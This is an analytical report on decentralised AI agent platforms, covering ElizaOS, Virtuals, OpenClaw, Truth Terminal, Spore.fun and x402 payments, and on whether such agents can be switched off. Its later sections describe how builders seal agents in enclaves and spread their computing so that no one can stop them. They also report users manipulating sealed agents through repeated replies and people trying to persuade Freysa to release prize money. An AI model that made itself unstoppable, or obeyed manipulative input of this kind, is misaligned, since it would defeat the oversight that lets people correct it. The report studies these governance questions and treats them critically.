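# Decentralised AI agent platforms and the governance of autonomous agents built on open models

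## What are decentralised AI agent platforms?

A decentralised AI agent platform is software, or a network of computers, that lets people run AI agents without relying on one company to supply the model, host the program and hold the money. Some are free programs that anyone can install, some are marketplaces where traders buy tokens tied to a particular agent, and some are networks that rent out computing power. In each, at least one part of the system that a single company would normally control is controlled by many parties or by no one in particular.

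An agent consists of a large language model and the software around it, called the harness. The model is a program that takes text and produces a continuation. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download, run and alter. A model alone only produces text. The harness supplies instructions, memory, tools and permissions, and runs a loop in which it carries out each step the model proposes and returns the outcome to the model as new text. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent up and keeps it running.

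Where an agent's model runs affects who can stop the agent. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, an interview study with developers, founders and experts in this field, point out that an agent built on a company's hosted model can be stopped by either its owner or the company. The owner pays for every step of the loop and can stop paying. The company can halt the agent at once by banning the account or withdrawing the service. If the owner runs an open-weight model on their own hardware instead, the company can no longer stop the agent, but the owner still can.

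The rest of the vocabulary comes from cryptocurrency. A blockchain is a record of transactions kept by many computers, none of which can rewrite it alone. Paying from a blockchain account requires a private key, a secret number held in software called a wallet. Because the blockchain checks the key and not the person, a program with a wallet can make payments just as a human can. A smart contract is a program stored and run on a blockchain, and its author can make it impossible to change. A token is a tradable unit issued on a blockchain, and in this field people often buy one to fund an agent or to speculate on it. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that decides by votes recorded on a blockchain, usually weighted by the number of tokens each member holds. Hu and colleagues give the example of ai16z, which they describe as a venture fund managed by an agent with recommendations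 from DAO members.

The most ambitious projects aim to build a self-sovereign agent, one that controls its own funds and can keep running without a human sponsor. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from autonomy. An autonomous agent acts without constant supervision, but somebody may still be able to take it over, which is impossible with a sovereign agent. People who write about these platforms often shift from "autonomous" to "sovereign" as if the words meant the same thing.

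### Six layers

The label "decentralised" is imprecise. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI built on blockchains, lists five criteria for decentralised AI, covering data, computing, model ownership, rewards and governance, and counts a system that meets "some or all" of them. A project that distributes only its computing may therefore carry the same label as one that has given up control of everything.

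*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) offers a finer scheme of six layers (model, training, compute, harness, identity and ownership), each ranging from centralised to decentralised.

A model is most centralised when it is proprietary and outsiders can reach it only through the company's servers and on its terms. It is most decentralised when copies of its open weights circulate on sites such as Hugging Face, in versions that strangers have retrained, merged or stripped of their safeguards, and the original developer cannot recall them. Training usually happens in the data centres of large companies, but a hobbyist can now adjust a published model on a single graphics processor, and a few groups have trained large models across machines that belong to strangers. More than 70 independent operators helped train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Where AI meets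 blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reports that the model matched commercially deployed open-weight models on standard benchmarks.

Compute means the machines used to train and run an agent. Amazon's cloud is centralised, since one company that authorities can find rents out the machines. A Mac Mini can run a compressed model of 27 billion parameters without any cloud provider seeing it. Decentralised compute markets such as Akash and io.net go further, letting independent owners rent out their machines through a blockchain protocol. Some networks add secure enclaves, which are sealed parts of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter.

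The harness may be the easiest layer to change. OpenAI controls the harness around ChatGPT, and users cannot alter its guardrails. ElizaOS and OpenClaw are open-source harnesses, so anyone can copy the code, rewrite the instructions or permissions, and change how an agent behaves within hours, without training a model. Hu and Rong treat Spore.fun, a project whose agents alter their own settings and produce offspring, as an extreme case.

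Identity and ownership concern the people behind the agent. Identity ranges from an operator whose name a company has verified, to one outsiders know only by a blockchain address, to no traceable person. Ownership depends on who can overrule the agent. This may be one user or company, a group such as a DAO that has to agree, or, in the extreme case, nobody. Hu and Rong also discuss assets but don't count them as a separate layer. A corporate budget may pay for the agent, or the agent may hold its own keys and pay its own computing bill.

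Hu and Rong argue that control over an agent can weaken even if no layer is fully decentralised, because partial decentralisation on several layers adds up. An operator under pressure on a commercial cloud can move the agent elsewhere. This is plausible, but the agent's dependencies add up too. Wu notes that when Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood went down within minutes while the Bitcoin and Ethereum blockchains kept running. An agent that keeps its money on a blockchain but runs its model on a company's server stops working when that server fails.

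### Four kinds of platform

The layers help to separate four things that share the name.

OpenClaw is open agent software that many separate operators run. It decentralises the harness, and each operator chooses a model and a machine to use with it. Nobody can recall the software once people have copied it, and variants such as Nano Claw already exist. But each running copy has an operator who can usually switch it off.

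Virtuals Protocol is an example of a platform for launching agents with tokens. Its toolkit lets people who write little code build an agent and issue a token tied to it. This spreads out the funding, since anyone can buy the token. Issuing a token does not by itself change who runs the model or who holds the keys, but a buyer can easily assume that control of the agent is shared as widely as the token.

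Spore.fun runs ElizaOS agents in secure enclaves on Phala Network, a decentralised compute market. Each agent issues a token, pays for its own computing and reproduces when the token's market value passes a threshold. Hu and Rong count five generations of offspring, and report that even the people who deployed the agents cannot inspect them, take their money or stop them.

Bittensor and Akash are networks that supply models or computing, which an agent's operator might buy, rather than agents themselves. Lui and colleagues classify Akash under compute and Bittensor under training, although customers also pay in Bittensor's token for answers from finished models. Much of the sector's money is in this kind of infrastructure. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted 855 token projects by function in *Web3 × AI Agents*, a market survey they have since extended to September 2026, and found that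 infrastructure held 75.9% of the total value. A token's value is a poor guide to use, however. Bittensor took in $43 million in the first quarter of 2026, but Akash earned only about $1 million from leases in the first quarter of 2025. io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but by Wu's figures only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day.

| Kind | Example | Layers near the decentralised end | Who can still change or stop an agent |
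|---|---|---|---|
| Open agent software | OpenClaw | Harness | The operator of each copy |
| Agents launched with a token | Virtuals Protocol | Funding; ownership too, if token holders vote | Whoever runs the harness and holds the keys |
| Agents sealed in secure enclaves | Spore.fun | Model, compute, harness, identity, ownership | By design, nobody after launch |
| Supply networks | Bittensor, Akash | Training or compute | The customer who runs the agent |

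One project can draw on several of these. Spore.fun, for example, uses open agent software, sells tokens and rents its machines from a supply network.

### From Truth Terminal to OpenClaw

Hu and colleagues date the phenomenon from 17 June 2024, when a bot called Truth Terminal began posting on X (formerly Twitter). Andy Ayrey, an artist and AI researcher from New Zealand, developed the bot from an earlier experiment. In March 2024 he had set two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus talking to each other endlessly, and published the transcripts on a website named Infinite Backrooms. *Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Ayrey retrained Claude for this experiment, but a correction below the post says that he only gave it long, strange prompts. A 2025 profile in Pirate Wires reports 9,000 conversations, one of which produced a mock religion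 around "goatse", an obscene image from the early internet.

Ayrey then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on material from these conversations. He had wanted a copy of himself, but a coding mistake filled the training data with the moments when he had provoked Claude into refusing. The resulting model sounded like a foul-mouthed teenager. A simple harness sent the model's text to a simulated computer terminal, where one command published a post on X.

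The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came across the account within weeks. On 8 July he began a public exchange with it, at the end of which he offered $50,000 in bitcoin. The money went to Ayrey's wallet. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024), written to correct the popular story, argues that Andreessen knew he was paying Ayrey rather than the AI, and that both men played along with the joke.

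Little happened for three months. Then, according to the LessWrong reconstruction, the account posted about an invented species, Goatseus Maximus, at 10.11 pm on 10 October 2024. At 11.17 pm another user linked it to GOAT, a new token with nearly the same name. At 1.16 am Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token, and twelve minutes later it posted that it did. Neither Ayrey nor the bot had created GOAT, which was launched on Pump.fun, a site for joke tokens. The tokens in circulation were worth $225 million within days and $1.3 billion at their peak.

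Most of the bot's own money came from gifts. A user on X prompted it to set up a wallet on the Solana blockchain, and others sent tokens there, some possibly as advertising. By mid-October the wallet held over 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024). As the price rose, the holding passed $1 million, and the press called the bot the first AI millionaire.

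Ayrey kept most of an operator's controls over Truth Terminal. Protos reported that he could change the code or end the project at any moment. He told The Defiant, in *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, that he controlled the wallet and meant to transfer it to a legal entity. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the Collective Intelligence Project, he described choosing among the model's possible continuations and steering towards the novel ones. He stopped it from publishing some posts, and after traders besieged the account he added a filter to reduce its dealings with cryptocurrency. He also said that Truth Terminal wrote all its own posts, which is consistent with his selecting among them if the model composed the text. In that case, Hu and colleagues overstate the bot's autonomy when they write that it "independently manages"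 its account and its wallet.

On 21 October GOAT fell by nearly 60% after a misspelling in one of the bot's posts, which some traders seem to have taken as a sign that a human had written it. Ayrey explained that the model's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter. That same day a brief endorsement of another token, Russell, raised its price by 30% within hours. The LessWrong post concludes that AI can manipulate markets, but the record supports only the narrower claim that posts from a popular account moved the prices of joke tokens. In the most important case, the account's owner had asked for the endorsement. In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation through which the bot can enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. The model was almost the only one of Hu and Rong's layers that was decentralised in Truth Terminal.

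Others soon had the tools to do the same. ElizaOS offered the harness as open-source code, and Virtuals let people launch an agent and its token with little programming. Hu and colleagues cite a figure of $10 billion for the total market value of such agents' tokens by December 2024. The boom peaked in January 2025, when Fartcoin, another token inspired by the bot's posts, was worth $2.4 billion.

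Prices then fell. Shen and colleagues' monthly series begins in March 2025, after the peak, so it misses the first part of the drop. The total value of the 855 projects in it still fell from $23.12 billion to $15.19 billion by August 2026, even though the number with a live listing rose from 387 to 854. These totals include whole blockchains and computing networks, so they are not comparable with the $10 billion. Of the 275 tokens that had a market value in April 2025, 195 still traded seventeen months later, and nearly all the loss came from surviving tokens whose prices had fallen. In a smaller group that Shen and colleagues traced individually, the median survivor kept 21.8% of its value.

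Developers kept working on the software without the tokens. Shen and colleagues found 441 blockchain-agent projects with public code and no token, 266 of which had been updated in the previous six months. OpenClaw, which spread in 2026, doesn't need a token either, and operators install it to have an agent rather than to speculate.

### The problem for governance

Truth Terminal would have given a regulator little trouble, since Ayrey was known by name and could have switched it off. Most AI rules are written for cases where such a person exists. Hu and Rong cite the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST and Anthropic's own safety policy, all of which address an identifiable developer, deployer or operator who can correct the system. Wu agrees that existing rules can assign responsibility when a company deploys an agent, but regards the anonymous developer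 on decentralised infrastructure as the unresolved case. Hu and Rong describe an accountability gap, where no identifiable person can be held responsible, and an incapacitation gap, where punishing a known person or securing their cooperation does not stop the agent. An operator of OpenClaw or a seller of agent tokens who hides behind a blockchain address creates an accountability gap but can still shut the agent down. Spore.fun's designers set out to create an incapacitation gap.

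## How does an agent on these platforms act, raise money and make payments?

An agent can act only while a computer runs its model, and someone has to pay for that computer. ElizaOS, Virtuals and OpenClaw all run a language model in a loop with tools. They differ in which tools the model gets, whose accounts it uses and where its money comes from. As a result, they also differ in how many outside companies the agent needs.

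### One message through ElizaOS

Developers extend the ElizaOS harness with plugins, which are optional packages of code. The DAO ai16z popularised the harness in October 2024 with its own trading agent. In January 2025 the project dropped that name to avoid confusion with the venture capital firm a16z. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined how the software works and interviewed people who build it for *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, which describes three stages that each message passes through.

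Suppose a user asks an agent to exchange one SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, for a stablecoin, which is a token meant to match the value of a currency such as the dollar. Components called providers first collect the information the model needs. One reads the wallet's balance, another fetches current prices, and another retrieves the earlier conversation. The harness adds all this to the user's message and sends it to the model.

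The model then chooses from a list of actions that this particular agent can perform. It might reply with a question, or choose a swap and fill in the tokens and the amount. Ordinary program code, rather than the model, turns a swap into a transaction, signs it with the wallet's private key and sends it to the blockchain. Afterwards, components called evaluators review the interaction and update the agent's long-term memory, so that a provider can supply that information to the model next time.

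The core of ElizaOS contains no trading functions, so an agent can write about investments but can't make them unless its developer adds a plugin for trading. The project's registry holds over 90 plugins, including one for Solana that adds transfers and swaps and another that adds trading on the exchange Hyperliquid.

Outsiders usually cannot see which plugins an agent has. The blockchain shows a wallet's transactions, but not whether the software or a person signed them. Yu and colleagues surveyed ten projects, four of which had public wallet addresses, and could not tell who had signed the transactions even for those four.

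How much an agent can do alone depends mainly on who signs its transactions. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) sorts existing designs into five patterns. Some agents only read the blockchain, some draft transactions for someone else to approve, some act within a permission that a person has delegated, and some sign for themselves. In the fifth pattern, several agents work together. Letting an agent sign is a big step because whoever has the private key controls the money, whereas a company can narrow or revoke the credentials for an ordinary web service. Mistaken payments are also final.

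Many projects claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the multi-university research group Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), calls this a misconception. It argues that a wallet gives an agent automation, since the agent can pay without waiting for approval, but doesn't make the model more intelligent or prevent the operator from turning off the server. Software can also make automatic payments through ordinary financial systems, without a blockchain.

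### How Virtuals sells an agent's token

Virtuals Protocol offers much of this as a managed service, and over 17,000 agents had launched there by September 2025. Its decision software, GAME, splits the model's choice into two steps. A planner uses the agent's goal to pick one of several specialised workers, which then carries out a sequence of functions. An agent meant to build an audience and trade might have one worker for posting on X and another for buying and selling. As with ElizaOS, the developer decides whether to include trading functions.

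Each agent also gets an account on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched. Virtuals represents the agent with a non-fungible token (NFT), a token of which only one exists. A standard called ERC-6551 lets the NFT have its own account, which serves as the agent's wallet and can hold money and make transactions. Whoever owns the NFT controls the account, so transferring the NFT also transfers everything in the account.

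Virtuals issues many interchangeable tokens for each agent and sells them to the public. Owning some of them does not by itself give access to the agent's account. The tokens are first sold on a bonding curve, a smart contract that sets the price by a formula and raises it as people buy. Buyers purchase directly from the contract, so they don't have to wait for a seller. The contract accepts only VIRTUAL, the platform's own token, so buyers must get VIRTUAL first.

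A widely used formula is the constant-product rule. The contract keeps a pool of two tokens and accepts any trade that leaves the product of the two amounts unchanged. For example, if a pool holds 1 billion agent tokens and 6,000 VIRTUAL, the product is 6 trillion, and the price of one agent token is 6,000 divided by 1 billion, or 0.000006 VIRTUAL. These numbers are illustrative and leave out fees. In a real launch, the platform sets the amounts.

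A buyer now pays 600 VIRTUAL, bringing the pool to 6,600. The number of agent tokens left in it must be 6 trillion divided by 6,600, or about 909.1 million. The buyer receives the difference, about 90.9 million tokens. The new price is 6,600 divided by 909.1 million, or 0.00000726 VIRTUAL per token. This is 21% higher because the pool has 1.1 times as much VIRTUAL and the number of agent tokens has fallen by the same factor (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21).

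Under the same rule, an early buyer can profit at a later buyer's expense even if the agent does nothing. If a second person also pays 600 VIRTUAL, they get only about 75.8 million tokens. If the first buyer then sells everything, they receive about 708 VIRTUAL, a gain of 108. The second buyer can then get back only about 492, a loss of 108.

| Step | VIRTUAL in the pool | Agent tokens in the pool (millions) | Price of a million tokens, in VIRTUAL |
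|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6,000 | 1,000.0 | 6.00 |
| First buyer pays 600 | 6,600 | 909.1 | 7.26 |
| Second buyer pays 600 | 7,200 | 833.3 | 8.64 |
| First buyer sells everything | 6,492 | 924.2 | 7.02 |
| Second buyer sells everything | 6,000 | 1,000.0 | 6.00 |

When the total value of an agent's tokens reaches a set threshold, trading moves to a pool on Uniswap V2, an exchange made of smart contracts that anyone can use. Uniswap V2 pools also use the constant-product rule.

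In this example the buyers' VIRTUAL goes into the pool and none of it reaches the agent. An agent raises money from such a sale only if it or its developer holds some of the tokens and sells them, or if the platform passes on part of the trading fees. An agent can therefore have very little money even when its tokens trade at a high price. The tokens of Vader AI, an agent on Virtuals, were worth $142.6 million at their peak, but according to Yu and colleagues its treasury never held more than $27,470. The ai16z agent's treasury peaked at $23 million, while its tokens were at one point worth $2.7 billion.

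An agent can also try to earn money by working. On Virtuals, agents find and hire one another through the Agent Commerce Protocol. A smart contract acts as escrow, holding the customer's payment until the job is done.

### OpenClaw and the operator's own accounts

OpenClaw needs none of this. The operator installs it on their own computer or a rented server and talks to it through an ordinary messaging app. It runs a loop much like the one in ElizaOS, but its tools are typically the operator's own files, web browser, email and calendar. The operator pays for the model and the electricity.

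An OpenClaw agent usually uses its operator's identity, whereas a Virtuals agent has its own. Its emails come from the operator's address, and when it uses the operator's saved card in an online shop, the purchase looks like any ordinary customer's. It can therefore do a great deal without a blockchain, but it depends on many companies, including the email provider, the card issuer and the shop, which each apply their own rules to the operator's account. The operator can also give the agent a wallet so that it can pay in stablecoins.

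### Paying for a service with x402

An agent with no human account behind it has more trouble making payments. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that software cannot become a customer of a bank or broker on its own. Someone has to open an account and pass identity and money-laundering checks, and the institution has to settle who is liable. A blockchain address requires none of these steps, so Gong expects agents to experiment on blockchains first.

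Payment size is another reason. Web developers have wanted very small payments since the 1990s, and HTTP, the web's basic protocol, has long reserved status code 402, "Payment Required", for them. Allen and colleagues argue that these schemes failed because nobody wants to decide whether a page is worth two cents. Software can make thousands of these decisions under a rule that its operator sets once.

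In May 2025 Coinbase released x402, a payment protocol that uses the old HTTP 402 status code. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) gives the example of an agent buying data from a weather service for 0.01 USDC, or one cent. USDC is a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle. The sequence below follows *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

1. The agent requests the data as a browser would. The server answers with code 402 and its terms: the price, the token, the blockchain and the address to pay.
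2. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation that names the payer, the recipient and the amount. It also contains a time limit and a number that works only once. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached. No money has moved yet.
3. The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that handles payments for many sellers. The facilitator checks that the signature is valid, that the amount and recipient match the terms, and that the payer has enough money.
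4. The server prepares the weather data and asks the facilitator to settle.
5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. One cent in USDC moves from the agent's address to the seller's.
6. The facilitator reports the result, and the server sends the data.

The exchange can be quick. Wang and colleagues print a sample authorisation with a time limit of 106 seconds. Some servers send the data as soon as the check in step 3 succeeds and settle the payment later, which is faster but leaves the seller unpaid if settlement fails.

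x402 checks a payment first and settles it later, much as a bank reserves money on a card before the shop collects it. But a card issuer can reverse a payment after a complaint, and nobody does this for x402. If the weather service takes the cent and sends nothing, the agent has no way within the protocol to get it back. Losing one cent hardly matters, but the loss could be serious if the purchase were larger or the fault repeated thousands of times.

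The facilitator is also a point of centralisation. Anyone may run one, but Wang and colleagues found that 15 facilitators accounted for 99% of x402 transactions. The agent's signature fixes the amount and the recipient, so the facilitator cannot change either. However, *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* notes that the protocol does not force the facilitator to do its work correctly, and that the agent cannot verify that it has. Payments in USDC also depend on another company, Circle, which can freeze the stablecoin.

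Coinbase has handed the x402 protocol to a neutral body, the x402 Foundation. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that this body had begun work with 40 members. Unchained's *x402 Foundation Joins Linux Foundation With Backing From Google Microsoft and Amazon* lists Visa, Mastercard and American Express among the early participants, so some companies that x402 might bypass now help run it.

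### How much agents pay

The tracking site x402scan lists over 150 million x402 payments, worth more than $40 million in total. A closer look at the payments makes it hard to accept these figures as evidence of economically meaningful activity, which is how Wang and colleagues use them.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, collected the x402 payments that known facilitators settled on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. The 136.7 million payments were worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. The researchers then traced where the paying wallets got their money and where the receiving wallets sent it. They treated payments as internal to one group if a single source had funded a fleet of wallets and the fleet paid an address linked to that source.

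By this method, 21.2% of the payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet had paid itself or the money had circulated within a closed group. Another 63.8% stayed within a linked group that some money did leave. The remaining 15.0% went to a recipient with no visible link to the payer.

Some of the payments are blatantly circular. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. A service named lnpay received 31.6 million payments, nearly a quarter of all x402 payments on Base, from 337 wallets that one funder had supplied with either $40 or $50 each. Of the $415,765 that flowed in, 98.3% went straight back to the funder, so the payments cost the funder about $6,900.

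The payment count is easy to inflate because facilitators pay the blockchain's fee, and there is a reason to do so because public rankings list services by number of payments. Ling and colleagues put the fees for all 136.7 million payments at roughly $356,000, about a quarter of a cent each. Traffic began its largest sustained fall when the largest facilitator started charging per payment on 1 January 2026. However, some of the fleets were shutting down at about the same time, and the data cannot separate the two causes.

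The real trade that remains could be worth anywhere from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure is what Ling and colleagues could show went from apparently unconnected payers to services in Coinbase's public catalogue, so it misses private services that aren't listed there. The upper figure covers everything that was not provably fictitious. It includes the linked groups, some of which may be companies that manage wallets for real customers and settle between them. The catalogue gives little reason for optimism, since its 25,163 listings on Base lead to only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned as much as $10.

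Even a genuine payment may not come from an AI agent. The blockchain records a valid signature, which a ten-line script can produce. Wallets that paid for advertised services were much busier at some hours of the day than at others, while the internal fleets ran evenly around the clock. This suggests that people initiated many of the genuine payments, possibly through an agent.

Shen and colleagues report newer figures, up to 1 September 2026, for a single payment contract on Base. It handled 432,913 payments worth $130,171, and half of them were for about an eighth of a cent or less. Monthly payments fell from 240,098 in March to 1,098 in August. Many x402 payments bypass this contract, so use of the protocol as a whole may not have fallen as much. Most of the value came from one day in December 2025, when $9,997 passed through a chain of wallets that halved it at each step, and the total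 counted the same dollars repeatedly. Both studies suggest that x402 works, but that an agent trying to support itself by selling services through it would find few customers.

### Where the model runs

An agent's wallet, token and payment protocol don't determine which computer runs its model. ElizaOS and OpenClaw let the operator choose. The easiest choice is a model hosted by a company, which the harness reaches over the internet through an application programming interface (API). At every step, the harness sends the company the full prompt, including wallet balances and past conversations, and waits for a reply. An agent with its own NFT account and thousands of token holders may therefore still depend on one company's servers for every decision. On Virtuals, a developer who uses the managed planner also relies on the platform.

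An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own machine does not need a model company to run it, and the prompts can stay on that machine. However, the operator has to buy the hardware and can use only models that fit on it. The agent's dealings with the outside world remain as centralised as before, because it still needs facilitators, a stablecoin issuer and the websites it uses.

A decentralised compute market such as Akash, Theta or io.net lets an operator run an open-weight model without owning the machine. The operator compares price, memory and, on some networks, location, then rents a machine and loads the model and the harness onto it. The network passes the payment to the machine's owner. The operator doesn't need approval from any single cloud company, but does have to trust a stranger's computer. Allen and colleagues warn that owners may overstate what their machines can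 do, and that the networks need ways to catch and penalise those who do.

| Where the model runs | Who supplies it | What stays centralised |
|---|---|---|
| Company API | The model's developer or a hosting company | The model itself, and the payment and web services the agent uses |
| Operator's own machine | The operator, with an open-weight model | Payment and web services |
| Decentralised compute market | An independent machine owner, with an open-weight model | Payment and web services; the machine's owner also controls that one machine |

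The compute markets advertise mainly on price. In late 2025 Theta promised savings of 50–70%, and Akash reported 70–85% compared with Amazon's cloud. Both figures come from the sellers and refer to the hourly cost of renting a processor. Allen and colleagues argue that customers should instead compare the cost of the finished work. A machine that rents for half the hourly price but produces text at a third of the speed costs one and a half times as much per word.

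The machines in such a market may be far apart and communicate over the public internet, which is much slower than the cables inside a data centre. This seriously hampers training a large model, because thousands of processors must constantly exchange results. Running a finished model is far less demanding. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, runs on 16 high-end processors, and smaller models need only one. Slow replies are also acceptable for an agent that reviews documents or posts a few times a day. Allen and colleagues therefore think such small jobs are probably cheaper on decentralised networks.

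They say "probably" because their survey found no systematic comparison of the same AI jobs on decentralised networks and on ordinary clouds. They conclude that there is too little data to predict when the networks will be cheaper. They also say the industry has shown that agents can pay with cryptocurrency, but has not yet shown with numbers that this works better than the centralised alternatives. IC3 gets part of its funding from the cryptocurrency industry, so it is unlikely to be biased against these networks.

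## Can anyone switch such an agent off?

An operator can normally stop an agent by turning off its server. Some builders try to give up this power so that strangers will trust the agent with money. They can put an agent's private key or code beyond their own reach, but in the cases researchers have studied closely, somebody can still stop the agent.

### Why builders give up the off switch

Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people with experience deploying decentralised agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They recruited them by emailing known developers and following up referrals. They also analysed ten public talks, eight of them from a 2025 summit on agents and the Ethereum blockchain, where the speakers included Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and ElizaOS co-founder Shaw Walters. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes and the others reviewed the results. Five interviewees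 worked for suppliers of decentralised computing, so the study is better evidence of why builders want such agents than of whether anyone else wants them.

The main motive was trust. People who buy an agent's token risk a loss if its founder suddenly sells a large holding. One developer said that an agent which holds its own keys reassures buyers, since no person can dump its tokens. Another asked how depositors could otherwise know that nobody had built a back door into the agent. Interviewees also distrusted companies that can change a service on their own. The creator of a social app gave the more practical reason that an agent keeps carrying out a group's policy when members leave, and nobody has to get up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction.

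The program may be no more reliable than the person it replaces. Hu and colleagues list deception, bias and invented facts among the known faults of language models, though one interviewee said that AIs don't trick people as humans do. If a sealed agent goes wrong, the seal also keeps out the people who could correct it. One developer compared this to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". On the social app, agents had already published posts that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete. A kill switch would help, but it would also put a human back in charge, which the builders had set out to avoid.

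Hu and colleagues call this a paradox. It is less strict than they suggest, because stopping an agent and taking its money are separate powers. If a switch halts the program without revealing its private key, the founder still can't sell the agent's tokens. But whoever controls the switch could abuse it by selling their own tokens just before using it. To limit this power, one interviewee proposed human "counselors" who could veto unusual actions, and another suggested a group whose members would have to sign jointly to freeze an agent.

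### How builders remove control

A builder who wants to convince investors that nobody can take an agent's money or secretly change its instructions usually follows four steps.

1. **Seal the key.** The builder loads the agent's harness into a secure enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data. The program then generates the wallet's private key inside the enclave, and no person ever sees it. The agent can hold passwords in the same way. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* presents an agent called TEE_HEE that has exclusive ownership of its own X account.
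2. **Prove which code is running.** The processor computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the code changes, and signs it. This signed statement is the attestation. Investors can compare the fingerprint with that of the published code.
3. **Fix the contracts.** The builder gives up the right to alter the smart contracts that hold the money or set the rules. From then on, nobody can change them unless the code itself allows it.
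4. **Spread the computing.** The agent rents its machine through a decentralised compute market and pays in cryptocurrency. If one owner refuses to host it, another may accept, so no single supplier can shut it out.

Attestation identifies the code without showing that it is safe, and a program with a kill switch can still produce a valid attestation. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees, a developer at a decentralised cloud company, described a system in which one person, a group or a DAO can hold the power to approve updates to a sealed agent. Investors who want to know whether anyone has kept such a power need to read the code as well as check its fingerprint. If the harness sends its prompts to a model on a company's server, the enclave doesn't protect the model.

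The first three steps guard against theft and tampering but do little to keep the agent running, because a machine's owner who cannot see inside an enclave can still unplug the machine. Only the last step addresses shutdown, and it works only if the agent can restart elsewhere.

### Infrastructural hardness

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, define infrastructural hardness as the degree to which the technical systems beneath an agent resist unilateral intervention, termination or collapse. It rises with the number of independent machines that run the agent. It is also higher if the agent alone controls its keys, if it can pay its costs without relying on one provider, and if no single party can change its code or rules. They also add path dependency, the extent to which past choices restrict later changes.

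Hardness is separate from autonomy. An agent on Amazon's cloud may trade all day without instructions, but it has little hardness because its operator or Amazon can stop it. A simple program with a few fixed rules can be very hard to stop if it runs entirely on a blockchain. A more capable model therefore doesn't make an agent harder to shut down under this definition. The definition also covers only what one party can do alone. If the operators of most of the computers that maintain a blockchain agreed to block an agent, they could do so regardless of its hardness.

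Hu and Rong argue that an agent gains protection from every layer below it, from the internet's cables up to the enclave, but acknowledge that it is also vulnerable to a failure at any layer. For shutdown, the vulnerability matters more, because losing any one essential part stops the agent. Looking for the part that is easiest to cut off is therefore more useful than adding up the protections.

### Spore.fun

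Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. Its sealed agents issue tokens to pay for their computing, and an agent may reproduce if its token's total value reaches $500,000. The parent copies its behavioural settings file, makes random changes to the copy and starts a child with its own wallet and token. An agent that doesn't reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, is meant to shut itself down and transfer its remaining money to a common fund.

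For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months, collecting 17,214 posts by the original agent, tracing transactions on Solana and interviewing core developers twice. That agent had thirteen descendants: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

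Hu and Rong give conflicting accounts of whether anyone can stop these agents. In *Sovereign Agents*, they write that even the original developers cannot terminate an agent or reach its private keys. Their earlier case study says that the developers have a kill switch and can end any agent at will. A developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues describes an automatic switch, which stops the server from running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. The case study and interviews are better evidence than the later, mainly theoretical paper because they draw directly on people who built these systems. The claim about the keys may still be correct, in which case a Spore.fun agent would be easy to stop even though its funds would be hard to steal.

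The developers also intervened in how the agents reproduced. Traders known as snipers ruined early launches by watching the wallets that paid for new tokens and buying the initial supply as soon as it appeared. The developers rewrote the launch procedure for the second generation and again for the third. Under Spore.fun's rule, only an AI may create an AI, but the agents still depended on human engineers to keep reproducing.

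Outsiders could influence a sealed agent without opening the enclave. The agents stored the replies they received on X and drew on them in later posts. Users exploited this by repeating an insult until an agent used it too. In another case, they mentioned a token so often that the agent began to treat it as its own. Two offspring called Adam and Eve had identical code, but when a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to their children, Adam rejected features for human interaction and Eve welcomed them. Hu and Rong attribute this to the agents' different memories and to the randomness of language models. Attestation would not have revealed the difference, because it would have shown the same program in both enclaves.

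### Freysa

Freysa guarded a pool of prize money, and people tried to persuade it to pay out. According to Hu and Rong, it judged each attempt, and no human could override its decision except by persuading it. They describe its sovereignty as real but limited to a single task.

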